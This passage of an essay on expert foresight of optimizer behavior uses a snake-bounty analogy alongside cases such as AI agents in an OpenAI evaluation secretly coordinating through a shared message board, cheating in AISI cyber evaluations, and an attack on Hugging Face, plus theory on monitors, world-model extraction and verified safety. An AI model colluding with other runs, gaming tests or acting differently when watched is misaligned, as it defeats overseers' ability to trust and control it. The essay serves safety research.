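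The same search limits what the case shows about the assumed graph, in which the runs are separate. If OpenAI started at least 20,000 agents, the 1,200 on the main board were at most 6 percent of them, and the graph may have been correct for many of the others.

METR is open about the limits of its work:

- OpenAI set the dates, and METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. The earlier boards, a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, the quality of the safeguards and the origins of the behavior in training were all out of scope.
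- Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They could not run the internal model behind about 95 percent of the agents.
- OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR says that, except where the report notes it, nothing else important to its conclusions was lost.
- The records were too long to read, so the investigators relied on AI agents to analyze them. These agents made mistakes, and they ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5 percent or so of the agents in the incident. METR could not rule out that the model had misled it.

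These limits leave more doubt about the agents' motives than about the causal graph. The investigators had the messages and could trace them to the runs that wrote and read them, which is direct evidence of arrows between runs.

### A network that experts had checked

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which measures how well AI models can attack simulated company networks, came closer to testing what experts can foresee. AISI built its earlier networks with a chain of weaknesses for the models to find, so the designers knew at least one route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on a harder network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted way in.

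People had looked for routes in this network before any model attacked it. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the network went through threat modeling, in which designers work out how an attacker might proceed, and a security design review. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the work took five months and that the National Cyber Security Centre carried out the review.

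| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The institute's head, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The designers' graph had no known chain of arrows from the attacker's starting point to control of the network, but the real network had at least one. Constantin adds that the models built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its networks before. Such a tool is a new variable that the attacker created between the starting point and the goal.

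The network and its designers were the same for all three models, but the defenses were adequate against GPT-5.6 Sol, the weakest, and failed every time against the two stronger ones. The fourth view predicts this, since a more capable optimizer can use routes that a weaker one can't.

Several facts weaken this result as evidence about the reviewers. A setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended, so the network they attacked was not quite the one the experts had reviewed. No defenders were active, and AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against cyberattacks. The experts also hadn't promised that there was no way in. The test was meant to show whether a model could find one, and de Zoete was surprised by how soon it happened.

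The setup error is also an example of the problem. A mistake in building a system can add an arrow that isn't in the design, so even a perfect review of the design would miss it. An inspection of the finished network might have found the error.

The 23 successful runs show that these two models can reliably break into this network, but they count as a single observation about foresight because they all concern one design and one review. Another team, or the same team on another network, might have done better.

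### Why collections of surprises mislead

Nobody writes a paper about a shortcut that the designers expected and closed. A collection of surprising cases therefore says little about how often experts are surprised. Even the reports of surprises mention routes that somebody had thought of:

| Case | Route that designers closed or forbade | Route that they missed |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson's chip | joining the input directly to the output | influence between cells with no wire |
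| Bird and Layzell's oscillator | mains hum | radio waves from computers |
| ExploitGym | getting the flag without using the specified flaw | messages between runs |
| Zero Energy | weaknesses that the designers removed | at least one path in the network as built |

Some entries in the middle column don't show foresight. Thompson adjusted his score only after finding that the program got stuck on circuits that copied their input. The ExploitGym instructions forbade other ways of getting the flag, but the agents still found one.

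The bias can be large. Suppose an optimizer could use 100 routes, and the experts list 90 of them and close all 90. The optimizer then uses the other ten, so only those ten appear in the record. Someone who relies on that record will find that the experts foresaw none of the routes in it, although they foresaw 90 of the 100.

Researchers can reduce this bias by examining every case of some kind instead of only the memorable ones. AISI did something like this in July 2026, when it reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. The report makes it hard to dismiss cheating as a few odd anecdotes, but it doesn't measure how many routes were surprising, because an agent can cheat in a way that everyone expected.

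Hindsight, by contrast, makes a route look easier to foresee than it was. Once people know that the agents met in the shared repository, it looks like the obvious place to check. Before the event, it was one of many things the runs had in common, along with the hardware, the network and the scorer. A fair test would measure how high a reviewer had ranked the repository beforehand, and how many other items on the reviewer's list were never used as routes.

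The wording of a list also matters, because the broader an entry is, the easier it is to claim afterwards that an expert had foreseen the route. "The agents may communicate through something they share" covers the message board, and "the circuit may pick up outside signals" covers the radio. "Something unexpected may happen" covers every case but doesn't help anyone decide which routes to close.

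We can't assume these two biases cancel out, because nobody knows the size of either. The recorded cases show that competent people miss routes, including some that a specialist could have named, but not what share of routes they miss.

### A study that could measure foresight

Researchers would have to collect the lists before the optimizer acts to measure that share. The snake office could do this before raising its bounty in 20 districts. It would ask several experts to list every way contractors might produce heads without killing wild snakes, and to give each a probability. It would then seal the lists until the season ends.

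Asking for probabilities prevents an expert from doing well by listing every route. One simple score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the contractors used the route, 0 if not), so lower is better. An expert who gives breeding a probability of 0.8 scores 0.04 if it happens. If she gives forged heads 0.1 and nobody forges any, she scores 0.01. Someone who puts 0.5 on every route scores 0.25 on each.

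The experts should also estimate the probability that contractors will use a route that isn't on the list. This is the probability ξ that Halpern and colleagues use for results an agent can't explain. If an expert says 30 percent for each district, about 6 of the 20 districts should produce an unlisted route. An expert who misses many routes but estimates this probability well is still useful, because the office can allow for surprises without knowing what they will be.

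Three precautions would deal with the biases in the existing evidence. First, the office would have to leave the listed routes open in some districts, since a route it closes everywhere can never be counted as a correct forecast. Second, it would have to report every district, including those where nothing odd happened. Third, the people who decide whether a route matches a listed entry should not know which routes the contractors used. They could judge a mix of real and invented routes, which would show whether the entries are broad enough to match anything.

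Leaving routes open in a snake district wastes some coins and produces some extra snakes. With AI agents, it could harm other people, as the attack on Hugging Face did, so researchers would have to run such a study in a closed simulation. The simulation would exclude some of the routes they most want to know about because, as Bird and Layzell explain, a simulation contains only the influences its programmers put into it.

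Two independent teams can also roughly estimate how many routes both have missed. Suppose one team lists 12 routes and the other lists 10, with 8 in common. The second team found 8 of the first team's 12 routes, or two thirds. If it found the same share of all the routes, its 10 routes are two thirds of the total, so there are 15. The two lists together contain 14, so about one is missing. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping.

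The estimate assumes that the teams think independently and that every route is equally easy to think of. Experts with the same training tend to miss the same things, so the true number of missing routes is probably higher than the estimate. For example, both teams might leave out farms across the river, and comparing their lists would not reveal the omission.

The study would be most useful if it repeated the test with optimizers of different ability while keeping the experts and the environment the same. If the experts list 80 percent of a weak optimizer's routes and the same share of a strong one's, more careful reviews may be enough as optimizers improve. If the share drops to 30 percent for the strong optimizer, a list that worked for one model is a poor guide to the routes a more capable model will use.

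## Can an optimizer's effects be bounded without listing its routes?

The official may not need to know how the contractors will produce heads if he can limit the harm they do. The four views disagree about this too. Someone who thinks no list of variables is complete can still accept a model that misses the contractors' routes, as long as the limit it sets on the outcome is correct. But any such limit depends on some fact about the district, and the official has to be sure that no unlisted route changes that fact.

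### A cap on payments

Suppose the office pays 5 coins a head but stops when it has spent 2,500 coins. It then pays for at most 500 heads, whether the contractors hunt snakes, breed them or cut heads in half. The office can work this out from its own rule alone. The limit fails only if someone gets around the rule, for example by robbing the treasury. Kovarik and colleagues want a realistic model to allow this kind of action.

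The cap also leaves fewer wild snakes. If the hunting equation reflects the contractors' costs, as the breeding equation does, the cheapest way to produce 500 heads is to hunt 367 snakes and take 133 heads from farms. Another 133 bred snakes escape, so 767 wild snakes remain, compared with 900 without the cap.

That figure is a forecast, and it depends on knowing about the farms. For a guarantee, the official needs to know how cheaply anyone can add a snake to the scrub. Let M be the most the office will spend, and suppose that contractors spend no more than they receive. If every method of adding a snake costs at least c coins, then:

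- W ≤ 1000 + M/c

This covers the worst case, in which the contractors kill nothing and spend all their money on snakes that end up in the scrub. On the known farms, an escaped snake costs at least 3 coins, as a farmed head does. But suppose the contractors discover they can scatter snake eggs in the scrub for a quarter of a coin each, so they have more snakes to hunt next season.

| Cheapest way to add a wild snake | Most wild snakes with a cap of 2,500 coins |
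|---|---|
| 3 coins (the known farms) | 1,833 |
| 1 coin | 3,500 |
| 0.25 coins (scattered eggs) | 11,000 |
| unknown | no limit |

An official who had never thought of eggs would take 3 coins as the minimum cost per snake and promise the district that there would be at most 1,833 snakes. He doesn't have to list every route, but he must know a minimum cost that holds for all of them. He could look for a physical reason why such a minimum exists. For example, if a snake must eat a coin's worth of mice to survive the season, it costs at least 1 coin to rear on any farm or in any cellar. That argument covers many routes he has never considered, but not the eggs, because snakes that hatch in the scrub feed themselves.

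A stricter guarantee also reduces the benefit. The office's best policy, a bounty of 3 coins, costs 900 coins and leaves 700 wild snakes. If each added snake costs at least 3 coins, a cap of 900 coins guarantees at most 1,300 wild snakes. To guarantee at most 1,100, the office would have to cap its spending at 300 coins. It could then buy only 100 heads and would probably end the season with 900 wild snakes.

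### Learning what the optimizer knows

The contractors must know things the official doesn't, or they couldn't earn so much from the bounty. He might be able to recover their causal model by watching what they do. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that this is possible under certain conditions.

They consider an agent that makes one decision and receives a score that the experimenter knows how to calculate. The experimenter changes the environment through local interventions, which set a variable to a constant, flip its value, or apply some other function to it. She can also choose between interventions at random, with probabilities she sets. Like the mouse in the mechanised graph, the agent knows what has changed before it chooses. Its regret is how far its expected score falls below the best possible in the changed environment.

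If the agent has no regret under every mixture of local interventions, its choices determine the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that affect its score. If its regret is at most δ, they determine an approximate model, which may omit the weakest arrows and whose errors grow in proportion to δ when δ is small. The theorem holds for almost all models, with exceptions such as those in which influences cancel exactly. It also assumes that no single policy is best in every environment.

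The proof depends on finding the point at which the agent switches from one choice to another. Suppose a contractor can earn 100 coins by hunting. Breeding earns 300 coins if the clerk accepts farmed heads and nothing if he refuses. An experimenter wants to know how often the clerk accepts farmed heads when police patrol the district. She sends out patrols and tells the contractor that she will let the clerk decide with probability q and otherwise order him to accept.

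The contractor breeds when q is low and hunts when it is high. If the contractor switches at q = 0.8, both choices must be worth 100 coins at that point, so the clerk's overall chance of accepting must be 1/3. Let p be the chance that the clerk accepts when left alone. Then 0.8p + 0.2 = 1/3, so p = 1/6.

The experimenter repeats the test without patrols, and this time the alternative is an order to refuse. If the contractor switches at q = 0.4, then 0.4p = 1/3, so p = 5/6. Without watching the clerk, she has learned that patrols affect the clerk. The full proof applies this method to each variable in turn, holding others fixed, and works back from the score to its more distant causes.

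The theorem and its proof cover only the stated set of variables. The experimenter had to think of patrols before she could send any, and she had to offer breeding as a choice. In their worked proof, Richens and Everitt assume that she knows the list of variables, and they exclude changes that alter the list. They also assume that the agent's decision does not affect the other variables that determine its score. This assumption fails for contractors whose breeding changes the number of heads, although Richens and Everitt expect they could extend the result to such cases.

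A companion theorem drops that last assumption. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that acts repeatedly and can pursue many different goals, some with several steps. The environment has a finite number of states, the agent can see which one it is in, and the probabilities of moving between states never change. Suppose that, for every goal of up to n steps, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Then its policy determines every transition probability P with an error of at most:

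- √(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The proof again uses the agent's choices between goals. For example, an examiner might ask the agent to choose between making an action succeed at most 20 times in 50 tries and making it succeed more than 20 times. The agent's choice shows which is more likely, and by varying the number 20, the examiner can estimate the chance of success on a single try.

For an agent with δ = 0.1 that can handle goals of 51 steps, the error is at most about 10.5 percentage points for an event with a probability of 50 percent, and about 2.1 percentage points for an event with a probability of 1 percent. The second error is small in absolute terms, but it is larger than the probability itself, so the recovered model might give the event no chance at all. The bound would therefore give little reassurance to an official worried about rare routes.

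Richens and colleagues also prove that nobody can recover any transition probabilities from the policy of an agent that is optimal only for goals it must reach in a single step. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, however, their method worked better than the theorem guarantees. The recovered model had a low average error even though the agents failed some goals completely, and the error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

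They see extraction as a way to keep up with AI systems that understand their environment better than their supervisors do, because the recovered model becomes more accurate as the agent becomes more capable. This would help the official if he had listed farms but didn't know how they worked. If he hadn't listed them, the states he asked about would not distinguish a district with farms from one without. A new kind of farm could also change the transition probabilities, which the theorem requires to stay fixed.

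Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, an introduction to the field for mathematicians, points out that a recovered model has to use somebody's variables, and asks whose they are. He suggests natural latents, variables that Wentworth and Lorell proved translatable between certain agents, as the beginning of an answer. The 2024 proof needs unlimited exact information about the agent's policy, and Levine lists as an unsolved practical problem how many experiments are enough when each one shows only a single action.

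The theorem also assumes low regret, meaning that the agent performs well during the tests. Contractors who profit from the official's ignorance could hunt whenever he was watching. They would lose money in those tests, which would violate the assumption, and the official might recover a false model.

### Predicting choices in a new setting

The official might not need the contractors' whole model, only enough to rule out some of the things they could do after a change. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows how much an observer can conclude about an AI's choices in a new environment from its choices and their results in an old one.

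They assume that the AI acts as if it were maximizing an expected score in a structural causal model, and that it is "grounded", meaning that this model correctly predicts the effects of each of the AI's decisions in the old environment. Many models can meet this condition and still make different predictions about the new environment. An observer can rule out a decision only if some alternative is better under every such model.

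In the paper's example, an AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. In training, 60 percent of patients recover with A and 40 percent with B. The AI must then treat patients who also take a second drug, which puts all of them in a blood pressure range that 40 percent of the training patients were in. Among the training patients in that range, everyone recovers with A and half recover with B.

Nobody has seen how the other 60 percent of patients would respond with their blood pressure in that range. With the second drug, the overall recovery rate could therefore be anywhere from 40 to 100 percent with A and from 20 to 80 percent with B, so A's rate minus B's lies between −40 and +80 percentage points. This is narrower than the −100 to +100 possible without data, but the observer still can't tell which treatment the AI will choose. Bellot and colleagues describe two models that fit all the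 training data, one with recovery rates of 80 percent for A and 20 percent for B, and the other with 40 percent for A and 80 percent for B.

The bounds become more useful when the new setting resembles common situations in the old one. If more than two thirds of the training patients had already been in that blood pressure range, with the same recovery rates, A would be better under every model, and the observer could rule out B. The bounds widen if the AI pursues something slightly different from recovery. If its own measure of health agrees with at least 90 percent of the recoveries, the difference by that measure can be anywhere from −64 to +82 points.

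For the first season at 5 coins, the official has no similar cases, because the office has never paid that much. The range he can calculate from earlier seasons is as wide as it would be with no data. Bellot and colleagues also prove that past behavior never rules out any decision if an observer knows only that the mechanism for some variable will change, but not how. Both environments in their theorems have the same variables, so an unlisted route is at least as hard to deal with as an unspecified change to a listed one.

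Such bounds reflect only what the data can support. With them, the official would have seen that three quiet seasons didn't prove a higher bounty safe. But he can't use them to determine whether it is safe unless he adds assumptions about how the contractors' costs and choices change with the bounty.

### Proving safety with a deliberately imprecise model

A model that is vague in the right places might cover routes that nobody has listed. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to build AI systems around such models. Their approach has three components:

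- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a proof that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or a limit on the probability that it doesn't

The definition requires the world model to cover all the AI's future effects that matter for the specification. Where possible, the model should be a conservative over-approximation, which allows everything that could happen and perhaps some things that couldn't. People are too complex to model accurately, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modeling them nondeterministically. The modeler specifies a set of possible behaviors without assigning probabilities, and the verifier has to show that the system is safe for every one.

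The payment cap is a small example. The official replaces the equation for F with the statement that the contractors may add any number of snakes up to one for every 3 coins they receive. The specification might be that there are never more than 1,900 wild snakes. The calculation that gives 1,833 is then the proof, and it holds for farms in the district, farms across the river and snakes in cellars, as long as adding a snake costs at least 3 coins.

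This is a strong answer to the claim that a model must list the optimizer's routes. But if the official requires that there be no more than 1,000 wild snakes, he can't approve any bounty, because the model is so vague that it allows contractors to release snakes and kill none. To approve a useful bounty, he has to rule out some of the contractors' possible behavior, and he needs to know that he is right to do so.

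Dalrymple and colleagues discuss the objection that the world may be too complex to model accurately enough. They first reply that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a guarantee for n steps holds with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With a 0.1 percent chance of error per day, that probability is about 90 percent for 100 days and about 37 percent for 1,000 days.

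The official still needs a value for ε, and his past seasons may not provide one. His original model made no errors at 3 coins or less. A capable optimizer is also likely to find a profitable action that the model wrongly rules out, rather than running into the model's mistakes at random.

They also argue that an AI that could reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. The contractors' success shows that someone can understand farms, but it doesn't give that understanding to the official who has to write the model for the verifier. Richens and colleagues, who want to use extracted models for safety proposals of this kind, identify the same gap as a major obstacle. They think it is reasonable to expect AI systems to become capable faster than people learn to model the environments those systems act in.

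Dalrymple and colleagues' most general reply is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to prefer a written model, since other people can inspect it. But they can easily overlook an omission. The official's first three equations did not include the sentence "nobody will breed snakes", so a reviewer would have had to notice that it was missing. The over-approximation is better in this respect, because a reviewer can question the sentence "every added snake costs at least 3 coins".

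Even when a proof is correct, the system can also fail in a way that its model leaves out. Dalrymple and colleagues report that attackers have broken into some formally verified computer systems by exploiting the physical properties of the hardware. Thompson's evolved circuit used physical effects in a similar way. Dalrymple and colleagues propose extending the proofs down to the hardware, with components that reveal tampering. They suggest starting with narrow tasks, such as building DNA synthesizers that provably can't make certain pathogens.

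They also recommend monitoring, in which a system watches for signs that the world model is wrong and hands control to a simpler backup if it finds any. The snake office could stop paying as soon as it received more than the 500 heads its model predicted. If the contractors delivered all their heads at the end of the season, this would save 2,000 of the 4,500 coins, but the farmed snakes would already have escaped into the scrub. Monitoring works best when the warning comes before the damage, or when the backup can undo it.

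By 2026 the verifier had become easier to build. Levine describes AI systems that take part in mathematical discovery and often produce formal proofs that a computer can check. That progress does not supply the other two components. For instance, a proof based on the assumption that OpenAI's test runs were separate would not have covered the agents that METR found working together through a message board.

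### Contracts that name only payoffs

Economists have debated a similar question about contracts. Two firms may want to trade a product that neither can describe yet because one still has to invent it. *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (Maskin and Tirole, 1999) argues that the firms can do as well as if they could describe it, provided they can assign probabilities to their possible payoffs. The firms write the contract in terms of those payoffs and fill in the physical details later.

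Dekel et al. (1998) give an example of why this might work. A commuter with good estimates of how long each route to work takes doesn't need to think about construction sites or ambulances. Dekel et al. add that unforeseen events matter more for contracts.

One difficulty with a contract on payoffs is that a court can't see how much a product is worth to its buyer. Maskin (2002), in *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts*, describes a procedure that makes the buyer report this value truthfully. Suppose the seller knows that the product has turned out to be worth 10 coins to the buyer, but the buyer claims that it is worth 6. If the seller challenges the claim, the buyer pays a fine, and the seller then offers the buyer a choice between buying the product for 8 coins and not trading.

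A buyer who valued the product at 6 coins would refuse to pay 8. The lying buyer gains 2 coins by accepting, which reveals the lie. If the buyer had told the truth and refused, the seller would have paid a fine twice as large as the buyer's. The seller therefore challenges only false claims, and the buyer does best to be honest. The same procedure makes the seller report production costs truthfully, and nobody has to describe the product in advance.

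The snake office could use the basic idea by paying for the result it wants. Suppose it hires one firm and pays it 5 coins for each snake the wild population is below 1,000 at the end of the season. If the firm's hunting costs are the same as the contractors', it kills 500 snakes and earns 2,500 coins. Every snake that escapes from a farm would cost the firm 5 coins, so it has no reason to breed any. It has no reason to scatter eggs either, even if the official has never heard of that method.

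This contract handles unlisted routes better than a cap does, but it requires the slow, costly count of wild snakes that the office was trying to avoid. If the firm learned to hide snakes from the surveyors, the survey count would become another proxy.

Maskin and Tirole's theorem also requires both parties to know the probabilities of their payoffs from the start, and the district doesn't meet this condition. The official knew that any number of wild snakes was possible, but he was certain that a bounty of 5 coins would leave 500. Maskin concedes that foreseeing payoffs may be too much to expect of real people.

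Both parties must also learn afterwards what happened. The contractors know which heads came from farms, but the clerk may not. Maskin and Tirole suspect that their result would survive if one side knew more than the other, but do not prove it. Maskin's procedure relies on the seller knowing when the buyer is lying, and an office that can't recognize a farmed head wouldn't know when to challenge a contractor.

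Another condition is that the best contract must give the parties the same payoffs in states that differ physically but leave their preferences the same. Maskin and Tirole point out that this fails in the standard model of an employer paying a worker whose effort it can't observe. There, profit is evidence of how hard the worker tried, so the best contract usually ties pay to profit even if profit changes nobody's preferences. An office that pays contractors to hunt where it can't see them is in much the same position.

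The contract also covers only the payoffs of the people who sign it. A firm that earns 5 coins for each missing snake might drive the district's snakes across the river instead of killing them. The survey would be accurate and the office would get the result it paid for, but the snakes would now be a problem for the people on the other side, who didn't sign the contract.
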